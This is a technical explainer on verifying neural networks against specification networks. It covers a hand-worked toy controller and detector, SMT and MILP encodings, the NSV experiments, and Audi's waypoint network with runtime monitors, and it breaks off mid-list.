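# Verifying a neural network against other neural networks in a single query

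## Checking one network against another: background and a small example

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input from some range. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody has tried, so it can't cover a range of real numbers, which contains infinitely many. The program that searches for the proof is called the verifier, and the network it checks, such as an image classifier or the controller of a car, is called the checked network.

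Most properties that people verify are short formulas about a single network. The best known is local robustness, which requires the network to keep the same label for a correctly labelled photograph when every pixel changes by at most a small amount ε. Many requirements can't be written this way. For example, there is no known formula over pixels for the first half of "If a stop sign is visible, the car brakes." A second network can express that half instead, but the verifier must then reason about both networks on the same image.

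### What a verifier does

A verifier treats a network as a computation graph, that is, a chain of simple arithmetic steps. Some steps are affine: they multiply their inputs by fixed weights, add up the results and add a constant. The others apply an activation function, very often ReLU, which is max(0, a) and so replaces negative numbers with zero. A toy controller shows the pattern. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and one output:

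f = ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

The graph has two input nodes, two affine nodes, a ReLU after each affine node, and an output node that subtracts one ReLU's result from the other's. The controller brakes when f ≥ 0.9. For any fixed choice of which ReLUs are on (positive argument) and which are off, the network computes a single affine formula, so f consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. Two ReLUs give at most four pieces. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, which cause most of the difficulty of verification.

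A verification query consists of the network, an input region (here the unit square) and a property that should hold for all inputs in the region. The verifier negates the property and looks for a counterexample, an input in the region on which the property fails. If the verifier shows that none exists, it has proved the property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same convention in the field's annual contest, where a specification lists the conditions for a counterexample and a tool proves the property by showing that no input meets them.

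An outsider can check a reported violation more easily than a verdict that the property holds. Evaluating the toy controller at (0, 0) gives f = ReLU(−1) − ReLU(0) = 0, which disproves the claim that it brakes on every input. The claim that f never drops below −0.5 is true, but no number of evaluations would prove it. Under the competition's rules, when two tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the tool that reports a violation, because the organisers can run its counterexample through the network. They have no such check yet for a verdict that the property holds, and they name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

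A verifier is sound if whatever it proves is true, and complete if it eventually settles every query. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, is incomplete because it computes guaranteed bounds on the outputs and returns "unknown" when they are too loose. SobolBox samples many inputs, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports a proof if the resulting range excludes a violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound, since an unsampled input could still produce an output outside the range.

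Complete verification can take a long time. One of the competition's benchmarks, which Edoardo Manino proposed, turns random Boolean formulas into ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A complete verifier can therefore solve Boolean satisfiability, and nobody knows a method that does so quickly in every case. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN, the tool that won in 2026, left 2,994 of 60,000 robustness queries on six image classifiers unsettled.

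Three families of method dominate:

- SMT solvers decide whether a logical formula with arithmetic can be satisfied, and they take the network as one long formula.
- Mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs) describe the network by linear constraints in which some variables, typically the ones that record whether a ReLU is on, must be whole numbers.
- Bound propagation passes guaranteed lower and upper bounds through the graph to the outputs, and branch and bound splits the query into smaller cases until the bounds settle each one.

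According to Ladner and colleagues, bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors currently performs best, though tools can combine families of methods. α,β-CROWN, for example, passes some smaller networks to an integer-programming solver. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or as missing its counterexample. Even when an algorithm is sound, the program that implements it can have bugs.

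### A detector in place of a definition

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use the example of a stop sign to explain the limits of formulas over pixels. The formula would have to capture every position, shape and orientation in which a stop sign can appear in the camera's view. They call writing one extremely difficult, if not impossible, and argue that anyone who had such a formula could program a detector from it and would not need machine learning.

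They get around the problem by training a second network, g, only to recognise stop signs. They call any network used this way in a property a specification network, and one that outputs whether an input meets a condition is a detector. The requirement then becomes an implication between two outputs: if g(x) is "yes", then f(x) is "decelerate". The "if" part is the antecedent and the "then" part is the consequent. A counterexample is an image for which the antecedent is true and the consequent is false.

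For the toy controller, let the detector be

g = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

and let it fire when g ≥ 0.5. One can picture x1 as the amount of red in the image and x2 as how nearly octagonal the red patch is, though nothing in the arithmetic depends on that. The property is now: for all x1 and x2 between 0 and 1, if g ≥ 0.5 then f ≥ 0.9.

### Why both networks need the same input

Verifying the two networks separately would show that, over the unit square, the detector's output g ranges from 0 to 1 and the controller's output f ranges from −0.5 to 2. Both ranges are exact, but they don't show which outputs occur together, so they can't rule out g = 1 while f = −0.5. No input produces that pair, because f reaches −0.5 only at (0.5, 0), where g is 0, and g reaches 1 only at (1, 1), where f is 2.

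A problem that contains both networks needs an explicit link between their inputs. Otherwise, a solver could give (1, 1) to the detector and (0, 0) to the controller, and report that the detector fires while the car drives on. Xie and colleagues give each network its own input vector and add a precondition that the two vectors are equal. Alternatively, both networks can branch off from a single set of input nodes, which makes a merged graph. Either method produces a product query, which is one verification problem that contains all the networks in a property, linked through their inputs.

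An obvious alternative is to find the region where the detector fires, then verify the controller only there. This is easy in the toy example, where the region is a triangle. For a detector that takes images as input, the region can consist of an enormous number of pieces, one for each on-off pattern that lets the detector fire. The product query leaves the region implicit, so a verifier can discard many pieces at once without listing them.

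### Older relatives: miters and product programs

Chip designers have used the same device for decades. After software optimises a circuit, they need to check that it still computes the same function. *Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking* (Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2006) describes the usual construction, a circuit called a miter, which contains both designs and feeds them the same inputs. XOR gates, which give 1 when two bits differ, compare each pair of outputs, and an OR gate combines the comparisons into a single output. A solver then looks for an input that makes this output 1. Any such input is a counterexample that engineers can use for debugging, and if none exists, the circuits are equivalent. The construction goes back at least to *Verification of large synthesized designs* (Brand, 1993), and *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (2026) still describes it as the standard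 approach.

*Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) writes the miter as a formula with four parts: the constraints of the specification circuit, the constraints of the implementation circuit, the constraints that connect the two, and the requirement that the final output be 1. Replacing the circuits with a detector g and a controller f, and the last requirement with "g fires and f does not brake", gives a product query.

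Two versions of a circuit often share much of their structure, so a tool checking a miter can find matching points inside them and compare them piece by piece. Aggressive optimisation destroys these matches and makes the miter harder to check. This piecewise approach carries over less well to neural networks, because a controller and a detector that different people trained for different tasks have no obvious matching points.

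Software verification came to the idea through security. Non-interference is the requirement that a program's public outputs do not depend on its secret inputs. Showing a violation takes two runs that agree on the public inputs, differ in the secrets and end with different public outputs. *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2004) therefore composes the program with a copy of itself with renamed variables, which turns a condition on two runs into an ordinary condition on one run of a larger program. The 2011 journal version gives the practical benefit, which is that standard program logics and model checkers apply to the larger program. Product programs generalise this construction, and *Products of Recursive Programs for Hypersafety Verification (Extended Version)* (2025) says they are important for the same reason, because existing tools can work on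 them.

Fairness in neural networks is a close counterpart to non-interference. Xie and colleagues define it as the requirement that two inputs receive the same output if they differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex or race. To check this, a verifier needs two copies of one network, with a link between their inputs that is looser than equality. Here too, users wanted to reuse existing tools. The first version of VNN-LIB, the common language for verification queries, assumed one network per query, so users merged their network files before calling a verifier, as Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) recount in *VNN-LIB 2.0*.

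### The toy property, solved by hand

The detector fires where x1 + x2 − 1 ≥ 0.5, which means x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5. Within the unit square this is the triangle with corners (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (1, 1). Neither input can exceed 1, so in the triangle each must be at least 0.5.

The argument of the controller's first ReLU, 2·x1 + x2 − 1, equals (x1 + x2) + x1 − 1. In the triangle this is at least 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1, so the first ReLU is on throughout. Only the second can switch, which leaves two cases.

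- Where x1 ≤ x2, the second ReLU contributes nothing, and f = 2·x1 + x2 − 1. This is the quantity that was just bounded, so f ≥ 1.0, with equality only at (0.5, 1).
- Where x1 ≥ x2, the second ReLU subtracts x1 − x2, which leaves f = x1 + 2·x2 − 1. This equals (x1 + x2) + x2 − 1, so again f ≥ 1.0, with equality only at (1, 0.5).

Wherever the detector fires, then, the smallest value of f is exactly 1.0. The property holds at the braking threshold of 0.9, with 0.1 to spare. If the threshold were 1.1, the property would fail, and (1, 0.5) would be a counterexample: the detector's output there is 0.5, so it fires, while f = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. A few points give a feel for the two functions:

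| Input (x1, x2) | g | Detector fires (g ≥ 0.5) | f | Controller brakes (f ≥ 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | no | 0 | no |
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | no | −0.5 | no |
| (0.2, 1) | 0.2 | no | 0.4 | no |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | yes | 1.0 | yes |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | yes | 1.0 | yes |
| (1, 1) | 1 | yes | 2 | yes |

With a threshold of exactly 1.0, the property still holds in real arithmetic, but with no margin, so rounding can make the program violate it. When x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5 − 2⁻⁵³, the exact sum x1 + x2 is slightly less than 1.5 and the detector stays off. In standard double precision, with the terms added from left to right, the sum rounds up to 1.5 and the detector fires, while f comes out as 1 − 2⁻⁵³, which is below the threshold.

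Networks run in floating-point arithmetic, but solvers often treat them as functions on the real numbers, a mismatch that Roy and colleagues list among the field's known problems. Under a compromise the competition's organisers chose for 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly, but its computed outputs may miss their constraints by up to 0.0001. A tool still gets full points for such a counterexample, but the result does not count as evidence against another tool's proof. A verifier can also allow for rounding inside the proof, as PyRAT does on ordinary processors, according to its developers. In the toy example at 0.9, the margin is much larger than any rounding error.

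### What the proof is about

The theorem at threshold 0.9 is that f is at least 0.9 on every input in the square where g is at least 0.5. This is a fact about two formulas, and it applies to stop signs only to the extent that the detector is right about them.

Suppose a photograph of a real but faded stop sign produces the input (0.2, 1). The detector outputs 0.2, so it does not fire, and the controller outputs 0.4, so the car does not brake. The car runs the stop sign, but the theorem is still true because it applies only when the detector fires. If the detector mistakenly fires on a red balloon, a controller that correctly does not brake fails verification. A detector that never fires makes the property true of every controller. In the toy example, any firing threshold above 1 would have this effect.

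The worst case for safety is a blind spot that both networks share, because a sign that both miss produces no counterexample. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training the detector on a different dataset from the checked network, and preferably with a different architecture and training settings. They also suggest that regulators or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference detectors. These measures make a shared blind spot less likely, but they do not prove that the detector is correct. Such a proof would need a definition of a stop sign, which was missing in the first place, so people have to establish the detector's accuracy by testing it on labelled photographs. This can still be worthwhile, since a detector that answers one yes-or-no question is much easier to test than a controller that steers a car.

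## The stop-sign property: two networks as one SMT formula

The most direct way to put two networks into one problem is to write both as arithmetic constraints and give them all to an SMT solver. Xie and colleagues do this for the stop-sign property. They define a small language for stating such properties, translate each statement into a formula, and decide the formula with a modified existing solver. The solver settled nearly every query, but the only proofs it found were probably vacuous, because the detector in them seems never to have given a positive output.

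### Stating the property

Xie and colleagues call their language NESAL, short for Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language. Every statement in it has the same form:

{ precondition } y1 ← h1(x1) ∧ … ∧ yk ← hk(xk) { postcondition }

Each h is one of the networks, and each arrow means that the network is run on its input and the result is stored in y. The sign ∧ means "and". The precondition is a formula about the inputs, and the postcondition is a formula about both the inputs and the outputs. The layout comes from Hoare logic, a 1969 notation for reasoning about programs, which is used to state that if one condition holds before a piece of code runs, another holds afterwards. A NESAL statement is true if every choice of inputs that meets the precondition produces outputs that meet the postcondition.

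Here is the stop-sign property, where x1 and x2 stand for whole images:

{ x1 = x2 } y1 ← f(x1) ∧ y2 ← g(x2) { y2 = yes → y1 = decelerate }

The controller f takes x1 as input, the detector g takes x2, and the precondition relates x1 to x2. When the precondition is just x1 = x2, one can instead use a single x in both assignments and leave the precondition as "true", as Xie and colleagues do in their experiments.

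Separate input vectors are useful when the link is looser. Local robustness, for example, becomes a statement in which the same network appears twice, once on a fixed image x* and once on a nearby image x:

{ d(x*, x) ≤ ε } y* ← f(x*) ∧ y ← f(x) { y* = y }

Here d is a distance between images. The language allows any number of networks and any number of copies of each, as long as both conditions are quantifier-free, meaning they contain no "for all" or "there exists" of their own.

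### From neurons to constraints

To decide whether a statement is true, Xie and colleagues first turn it into one formula, which they call the verification condition:

ψ = (precondition ∧ assignments) → postcondition

The statement holds if ψ is valid, meaning true for all values of its variables. As in any verification query, the solver gets the negation, which is true exactly when the "if" part holds and the "then" part fails:

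¬ψ = precondition ∧ assignments ∧ ¬postcondition

A solver for arithmetic doesn't know what f and g mean, so the translation replaces each assignment with a description of the network's computation. It gives every neuron a real variable X for its output. For an input neuron, X is just the input value. For a ReLU neuron, the translation adds a helper variable Y for the weighted sum that enters the neuron, and three constraints:

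- Y equals the sum of the previous layer's variables, each multiplied by its weight.
- If Y ≤ 0, then X = 0.
- If Y > 0, then X = Y.

The conjunction of these constraints over all neurons of f is a formula φf. Xie and colleagues show by induction over the layers that once the input variables are fixed, only one assignment to the remaining variables satisfies φf, namely the values that the neurons compute. A solution of φf is therefore a complete record of one run of f. For two networks f and g, the translation joins the two formulas, so a solution of φf ∧ φg records one run of each. The precondition ensures that both runs start from the same image.

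The last part of the formula is the negated postcondition, "y2 = yes and y1 ≠ decelerate". Suppose the controller outputs a score for each of its four commands (left, right, accelerate, decelerate) and the car follows the command with the highest score. Then "y1 ≠ decelerate" means that at least one of the other three commands has a higher score than "decelerate", which can be written as an "or" over three comparisons.

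With ReLU networks, the whole formula is in linear real arithmetic, which allows sums, multiplication by constants, comparisons, and logical connectives. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) builds its specification language on the same logic and notes that it is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer. That algorithm may take a very long time.

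By the correctness theorem, the network satisfies the property exactly when ¬ψ is unsatisfiable, and any solution of ¬ψ contains inputs that violate the property. Theorem 1 in the extended version of the paper has "satisfiable" where it should have "unsatisfiable". This must be a slip, because the same sentence equates the condition with ψ being valid, and a formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable.

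### The toy property as a formula

The toy controller and detector from the previous section are small enough to write out in full. The controller takes inputs x1 and x2, and the detector takes its own copies, x1′ and x2′. We write s for weighted sums and r for ReLU outputs.

| Part of ¬ψ | Constraints |
| --- | --- |
| Input region | 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 |
| Link | x1 = x1′ and x2 = x2′ |
| Controller, first ReLU | s1 = 2·x1 + x2 − 1; if s1 ≤ 0 then r1 = 0; if s1 > 0 then r1 = s1 |
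| Controller, second ReLU | s2 = x1 − x2; if s2 ≤ 0 then r2 = 0; if s2 > 0 then r2 = s2 |
| Controller, output | f = r1 − r2 |
| Detector, ReLU | s3 = x1′ + x2′ − 1; if s3 ≤ 0 then r3 = 0; if s3 > 0 then r3 = s3 |
| Detector, output | g = r3 |
| Negated postcondition | g ≥ 0.5 and f < 0.9 |

A solver has to find values for these twelve variables that satisfy every row, or show that there are none. Each ReLU is either off or on, so the table stands for eight systems of ordinary linear inequalities. Most of them fail quickly:

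- In four systems the detector's ReLU is off. They would need g = 0 and g ≥ 0.5 at once.
- In two more, the detector's ReLU is on but the controller's first ReLU is off. The detector requires x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 and the controller requires 2·x1 + x2 ≤ 1. Subtracting one from the other gives x1 ≤ −0.5, which is outside the square.
- In the last two, the detector's ReLU and the controller's first ReLU are both on. These are the two cases solved by hand earlier, where f ≥ 1, which contradicts f < 0.9.

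All eight systems are infeasible, so ¬ψ is unsatisfiable and the property holds. A linear-programming engine finds such combinations of inequalities automatically. The constraint g ≥ 0.5 alone removes half of the cases.

If the braking threshold were 1.1 instead of 0.9, the formula would be satisfiable, and the solver could return x1 = x1′ = 1, x2 = x2′ = 0.5, s1 = r1 = 1.5, s2 = r2 = 0.5, s3 = r3 = 0.5, f = 1 and g = 0.5. The first four values are the counterexample, and the rest show how each network reached its output. Deleting the link row would make the formula satisfiable even at 0.9.

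### Why the solver need not know which network is the specification

The formula joins the constraints for g, the specification, and f, the network to check, in one conjunction, where order doesn't matter. No row of the table marks these roles. The formula treats the two networks differently only in the postcondition, where g appears in the "if" part and f in the "then" part.

We can ask other questions about the same pair of networks by changing only the last row. For example, to check whether the toy controller brakes only when the detector fires, we change the last row to f ≥ 0.9 and g < 0.5. The new formula has a solution at (0.7, 0.7), where the controller outputs 1.1 and brakes, while the detector outputs 0.4 and stays off.

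It also means that a counterexample doesn't show which network is wrong. At (0.7, 0.7), the controller may be braking unnecessarily, or the detector may be missing a sign. Someone has to look at the input to decide which.

General-purpose SMT solvers such as Z3 can take the formula directly. Specialised solvers for neural networks also work, although they accept ReLU constraints only as facts and can't handle negated ones. Xie and colleagues point out that this limitation doesn't matter here, because ¬ψ negates only the postcondition, not the networks' constraints.

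### Three changes to Marabou

Xie and colleagues chose Marabou, a specialised solver, for their own tool. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes the original Marabou as a from-scratch re-implementation of an earlier procedure, Reluplex, with its own linear-programming engine. The original Marabou accepted only one network per query, as did the first version of VNN-LIB.

Xie and colleagues made three changes:

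- They extended the input language so that a query can contain several networks and a NESAL property.
- They added bookkeeping that records which variables and constraints belong to which network.
- They extended the reporting, so that a counterexample can contain inputs to several networks or relate several networks to each other.

All three concern the solver's input and output. Marabou's core, which searches for a solution, needed no substantial change. The result is called NSV, for Neuro-Symbolic Verifier. Later approaches do not modify the solver. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) compiles the formula itself into network layers, and VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a query declare several networks.

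### The experiments

Xie and colleagues tested NSV on two image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains photographs of 43 types of German traffic sign, of which they used the first ten as test cases. They checked three properties:

- P1: if a detector for class c fires, then the classifier outputs c. This is a simplified stop-sign property, with a label in place of a driving command.
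- P2: if the image resembles the training data and the classifier outputs c, then it does so with high confidence. The specification network here is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reproduce it.
- P3: two networks with the same inputs and outputs differ by at most ε in every output. This is the miter from chip design with a tolerance added.

They trained all networks themselves, with ReLU activations, and shrank most of the images to keep the verification tractable.

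| Property | Dataset | Image size | Hidden neurons in checked network | Hidden neurons in specification network | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | MNIST | 28 × 28 | 30 | 30 | counterexamples, one timeout |
| P1 | GTSRB | 16 × 16 | 36 | 15 | proved throughout |
| P2 | MNIST | 14 × 14 | 10 | 10 | counterexamples |
| P2 | GTSRB | 16 × 16 | 10 | 10 | counterexamples |
| P3 | MNIST | 28 × 28 | 60 | 60 | counterexamples |
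| P3 | GTSRB | 16 × 16 | 105 | 105 | counterexamples |

Each dataset had 10 queries for P1, 200 for P2 (ten reconstruction tolerances ε times twenty confidence thresholds δ) and 10 for P3 (ten values of ε). Repeating these queries with five sets of networks gave 2,200 tasks across all datasets. Each task had a time limit of 1,800 seconds on a machine with a 1.8 GHz Intel i5 processor and 8 GB of memory.

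The software performed well, finishing almost every task, but it produced few guarantees. Only the 50 tasks for P1 on GTSRB ended in proofs, and nearly all the others ended in counterexamples. Xie and colleagues attribute the failures to having done nothing during training to make the properties hold.

The failures of P3 are unsurprising, because it requires two separately trained networks to agree on each raw score to within 0.05 to 0.14 on every possible image, including pure noise. The failures of P1 on MNIST are also hard to interpret, because its precondition is "true" and the solver can therefore pick any image on which the detector fires and the classifier disagrees. As printed, the formula doesn't restrict pixels to a valid range. A practical query should do so, as the toy formula does in its first row.

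### Fifty proofs that were probably vacuous

For P1 on GTSRB, NSV proved that whenever the detector fires, the classifier agrees with it, for all ten classes and all five sets of networks. In the extended version of the paper, Xie and colleagues suggest that the classifiers satisfied the property because the images had low resolution. In the published conference version, they instead believe the property was vacuously true because the detector did not detect the class, so any classifier would satisfy it.

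They offer this as a belief and report no separate check, but it fits the results well. A proof of P1 covers every possible 16 × 16 image, and nobody had trained the classifier to agree with the detector. If a detector fired on any image, there would probably be at least a few images nearby on which the classifier prefers another sign. On MNIST the solver found such images in every query it finished. None of the 50 GTSRB queries had any, and it is much more likely that the detectors never fired than that the classifiers were perfect.

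A detector could also plausibly end up this way. The GTSRB detectors had 15 hidden neurons in three layers of five. If all five neurons in one layer stay at zero, the output is the same for every image. A constant "no" would also score well in training if most training images showed other signs.

A second query would catch the problem by leaving out the classifier and having the solver search for any input on which the detector fires. The toy detector fires at (1, 0.5), for example, so the toy theorem is not vacuous. Running the detector on a few real photographs of the sign would take even less work and be more useful, because it would test whether the detector fires on the right images.

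Xie and colleagues kept the images and networks small so that the solver could handle them, but a network that small, reading 256 numbers per image, may be unable to recognise the stop sign at all. A detector used in a specification has to be accurate, and accuracy usually requires a larger network, which is harder to verify.

### An autoencoder as the antecedent

P2 deals with a different problem. When a property covers all possible images, most of those images and most of the counterexamples look like static. Few people care whether a digit classifier is confident about static. It would be more useful to restrict the property to realistic images, but "realistic" is as hard to define over pixels as "contains a stop sign".

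Xie and colleagues again use a network in place of the definition. An autoencoder trained on digits has learned to reproduce digits, so a large difference between an image and its reproduction suggests that the image is unlike the training data. To restrict any property P to familiar images, they write

{ true } y1 ← f(x) ∧ y2 ← g(x) { d(x, y2) ≤ ε → P(x, y1) }

where g is the autoencoder and d is the largest difference in any single pixel. This distance suits a solver well. The condition d(x, y2) ≤ ε amounts to two linear inequalities per pixel, and because it stands in the "if" part, the negation leaves it as a plain list of constraints. In P3, a similar distance stands in the "then" part. Its negation is an "or" over all the outputs that might differ by too much, which gives the solver more cases to consider.

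For P2, the property P is that if the classifier outputs c, its confidence exceeds δ. Confidence is the score for c minus the sum of the other scores divided by the number of classes, so it is also linear. The formula doesn't include the true class, so a classifier that confidently labels every 7 as a 1 could satisfy it. The formula is therefore weaker than the property Xie and colleagues describe, which requires the network to classify familiar images correctly and with high confidence.

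To see what the autoencoder contributes, the researchers removed it and ran the remaining one-network property on the MNIST classifiers with the original Marabou. The counterexamples were often random noise, and they found none that looked close to the original data. With the autoencoder, they show two counterexamples that look much more like digits. This helps with debugging, because an engineer can learn more from an ambiguous digit than from noise. However, the only evidence for this benefit is two selected pictures, and the researchers don't report how often the counterexamples look like digits.

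There is also reason to doubt that an input resembles the training data just because the autoencoder reproduces it. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that autoencoders can reproduce some inputs almost perfectly even when those inputs are far from all their training data. ReLU networks are especially prone to this because no more neurons switch on or off beyond the edge of the data. The network therefore continues as a linear map, which can keep reproducing its input over long distances in some directions.

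They found the same kind of failure on MNIST, in an autoencoder they had trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They constructed an image with a reconstruction error of 0.014, whereas the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. The image shared some features with the digits but resembled none of them. The problem appeared only in some runs, depending on the choice of digits and the random starting weights.

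This matters more in verification than in ordinary use. An anomaly detector in a factory may never receive one of these strange inputs by chance, but a solver searches the entire input space and may return any point that satisfies the constraints. If the autoencoder reproduces a non-digit and the classifier classifies it with low confidence, that non-digit is a valid counterexample to P2.

The opposite error, excluding real digits, is less visible. If the autoencoder reproduces a real digit badly, that digit falls outside the antecedent, and a proof of P2 would not cover it. This could apply to many real digits, because the autoencoder has ten hidden neurons for 196 pixels and the antecedent limits the error in every pixel. Xie and colleagues don't report how many test images meet this limit.

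### What tests on small networks can show

Xie and colleagues say they wanted to show that the method can run on existing solvers and gives better counterexamples, not to measure absolute performance or scaling to huge networks. Their results support the claim about existing solvers. The formula is correct, the changes to Marabou are small, and queries with up to 210 hidden neurons finished within half an hour.

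It is unclear whether the method could handle the networks in a real car. The GTSRB classifiers for P1 have about 4,000 weights and constants. The benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe for the 2026 competition include traffic-sign networks with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, on images of up to 64 × 64 pixels, and an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

Even these figures don't show that a stop-sign property would now be feasible to verify at that size, because the traffic-sign queries test only local robustness. In the small region around one photograph, many neurons can't switch between off and on. P1 covers every possible image, so bounds on the inputs rule out far fewer cases. Adding a detector makes this worse, because two networks with n and m ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ on-off patterns between them.

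*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) goes further, arguing that solver-based methods such as this one cannot scale to high-dimensional inputs and large networks. It recommends relaxation, which replaces the exact constraints with looser ones that are easier to compute. Relaxation would speed up a product query but lose completeness unless the verifier then splits the query into smaller cases.

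### An extension: generators in the specification

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) build directly on this work in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*. They want to prove that a classifier's label for an image stays the same when, for example, fog is added. As with stop signs, no simple formula describes fog, so they train a network to generate it. This generator takes a clean image and a short list of numbers z, and outputs an altered image. The property is that for all z within δ of zero, the classifier gives the altered image the same label as the original.

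In the stop-sign property, the controller and the detector both read the same image. Wu and colleagues instead feed the generator's output into the classifier, which makes a single network whose free inputs are the numbers z. Every image in the query is then one that the generator can produce from a given photograph, so the solver cannot return arbitrary noise.

This required a new technique because image generators often end in a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that linear arithmetic can't express exactly. Wu and colleagues enclose the curve between straight lines and solve the easier problem that results. If the property holds for the enclosure, it also holds for the real network. If the solver finds a counterexample, they check it against the true curve. If the counterexample exists only because of the enclosure, they tighten the lines around that point and try again.

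This approach proved more than the best existing verifiers could on MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, for shifts that included brightness, contrast, blur and fog. The team behind Marabou later contributed a similar problem to the annual competition, with a generator that shears handwritten digits. Ladner and colleagues list it as having 72 queries and between 342,000 and 855,000 parameters. The problem is far larger than anything in the 2022 experiments with NSV, but each query covers only altered versions of one image.

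The guarantee still depends on the specification network. Wu and colleagues call this an obvious limitation, since if the generator has learned unrealistic fog, the proof applies only to unrealistic fog. They advise looking at each counterexample to decide which network failed. The generator needs more training data if the altered image looks wrong, but the classifier is at fault if the image looks like a plausible foggy photograph.

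## Audi's waypoint network: a detector on shared layers, encoded as an integer program

If a detector is a separate network that takes the image as input, all of its neurons must be added to a query that may already be too large to solve. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2020) avoids this for a driving network that Audi developed. Its detector uses features that the driving network has already computed, and the proof covers only the layers after that point. The query is then small enough for an exact solver, but any mistake in the shared layers also affects the detector.

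### A detector that reads neurons instead of pixels

Audi's network takes a camera image and outputs an orientation and the next waypoint for the car to drive towards. Researchers call this direct perception because the network skips the usual step of finding objects and lane markings. The network acts as a hot standby, a backup that is always running.

One requirement is that the network never suggests steering strongly left when the road bends strongly right. As with stop signs, nobody can write "the road bends right" as a formula over pixels. Such networks are also hard to verify because they often take images with millions of pixels as input and have many layers.

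To build the detector, people label images by whether the road bends right. The researchers pick a layer l near the output, run each image through the checked network up to that layer, and train a small network to predict the label from the values of the neurons there. If x is the image and n is the list of neuron values at layer l, the arrangement is:

n = e(x), f(x) = t(n), g(x) = h(n)

Here e stands for the early layers, t for the remaining layers of the checked network, and h for the small network. The merged graph has one trunk and two branches. Both branches receive the same n, so the query needs no extra constraint to link them.

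### Why the proof can skip the early layers

The full product query is whether some image x makes h(e(x)) "yes" and t(e(x)) dangerous. By Lemma 1 in the paper, no such image exists if no list of real numbers n makes h(n) "yes" and t(n) dangerous.

If a dangerous image existed, running it through the early layers would produce an n that satisfies both conditions, which contradicts the assumption that no such n exists. The verifier can therefore ignore the early layers, however many there are, and remain sound.

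It does lose completeness, because the solver may return an n that no image can produce, and such an n gives no information about the car. Lemma 2 reduces this problem by restricting the search to a set S that contains e(x) for every possible input x. The same argument still holds, because the n of any dangerous image would lie in S.

Bound propagation through the early layers can supply such a set, but the set is often very loose because the method doesn't track which values occur together. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) gives a small example with two inputs between −1 and 1.1. Interval bounds put a later neuron's maximum at 12.4, while an exact solver finds a maximum of 6.2. The interval bound is higher because it allows two earlier neurons to reach their maximum of 3.1 together, although one needs x1 = 1.1 and the other needs x1 = −1.

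Even a perfectly tight S would include the features of nonsense images. Cheng, Huang and their co-authors report that if every pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, a proof attempt always ends in counterexamples that experts reject as unrealistic, such as images without texture.

### Bounds from the training data, and a monitor

The Audi study therefore used a smaller set, S̃. The researchers ran the training images through the network and recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron at layer l. For example, if a neuron took the values 0, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.6, its recorded range is −0.1 to 0.6. The verifier searches only within these ranges.

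The theorem becomes conditional. If the features of an image lie in S̃ and the detector fires, then the output is not dangerous. Images seen on the road may not meet the first condition, so the car needs a runtime monitor, a program that checks whether each image's neuron values at layer l fall within their recorded ranges. When a value falls outside its range, the monitor warns that the proof does not apply, and something else must keep the car safe.

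The check is exact and needs only two comparisons per neuron, but it can raise too many alarms in normal driving. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, tested monitors on a waypoint network on a laboratory race track. The best ordinary monitor gave a false warning on 0.62% of images, which at 30 images a second would average about one every five seconds. Cheng then widened the ranges by computing, for each training image, how much small disturbances could change each neuron's value. False warnings fell to 0.125%, and the monitor still detected about as many of the dark scenes, construction sites and icy patches. Some other monitors gave no false warnings but rarely gave any warnings at all.

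Wider ranges make the proof harder because the verifier has to rule out danger over a larger set. The ranges can also go out of date. On a one-tenth-scale car, Cheng and Yan enlarged the ranges whenever the monitor detected a value outside them, then verified the network again. Because they reused parts of the old proof, verifying it again took only 0.16% to 5.27% of the original time.

Separate ranges for each neuron form a box, which can contain many combinations of values that never occur. In some cases the Audi study also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons in the layer. These bounds remove corners of the box, and they are still linear constraints that a solver and a monitor can handle.

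### Encoding a ReLU with a binary variable

A MILP solver accepts only linear constraints, and a ReLU has a crease. The encoding adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1 and records whether the ReLU is off or on. Let s be the weighted sum that enters the ReLU and r its output, and suppose that s is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. (This l is a lower bound, not the layer number.) The four constraints are:

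- r ≥ 0
- r ≥ s
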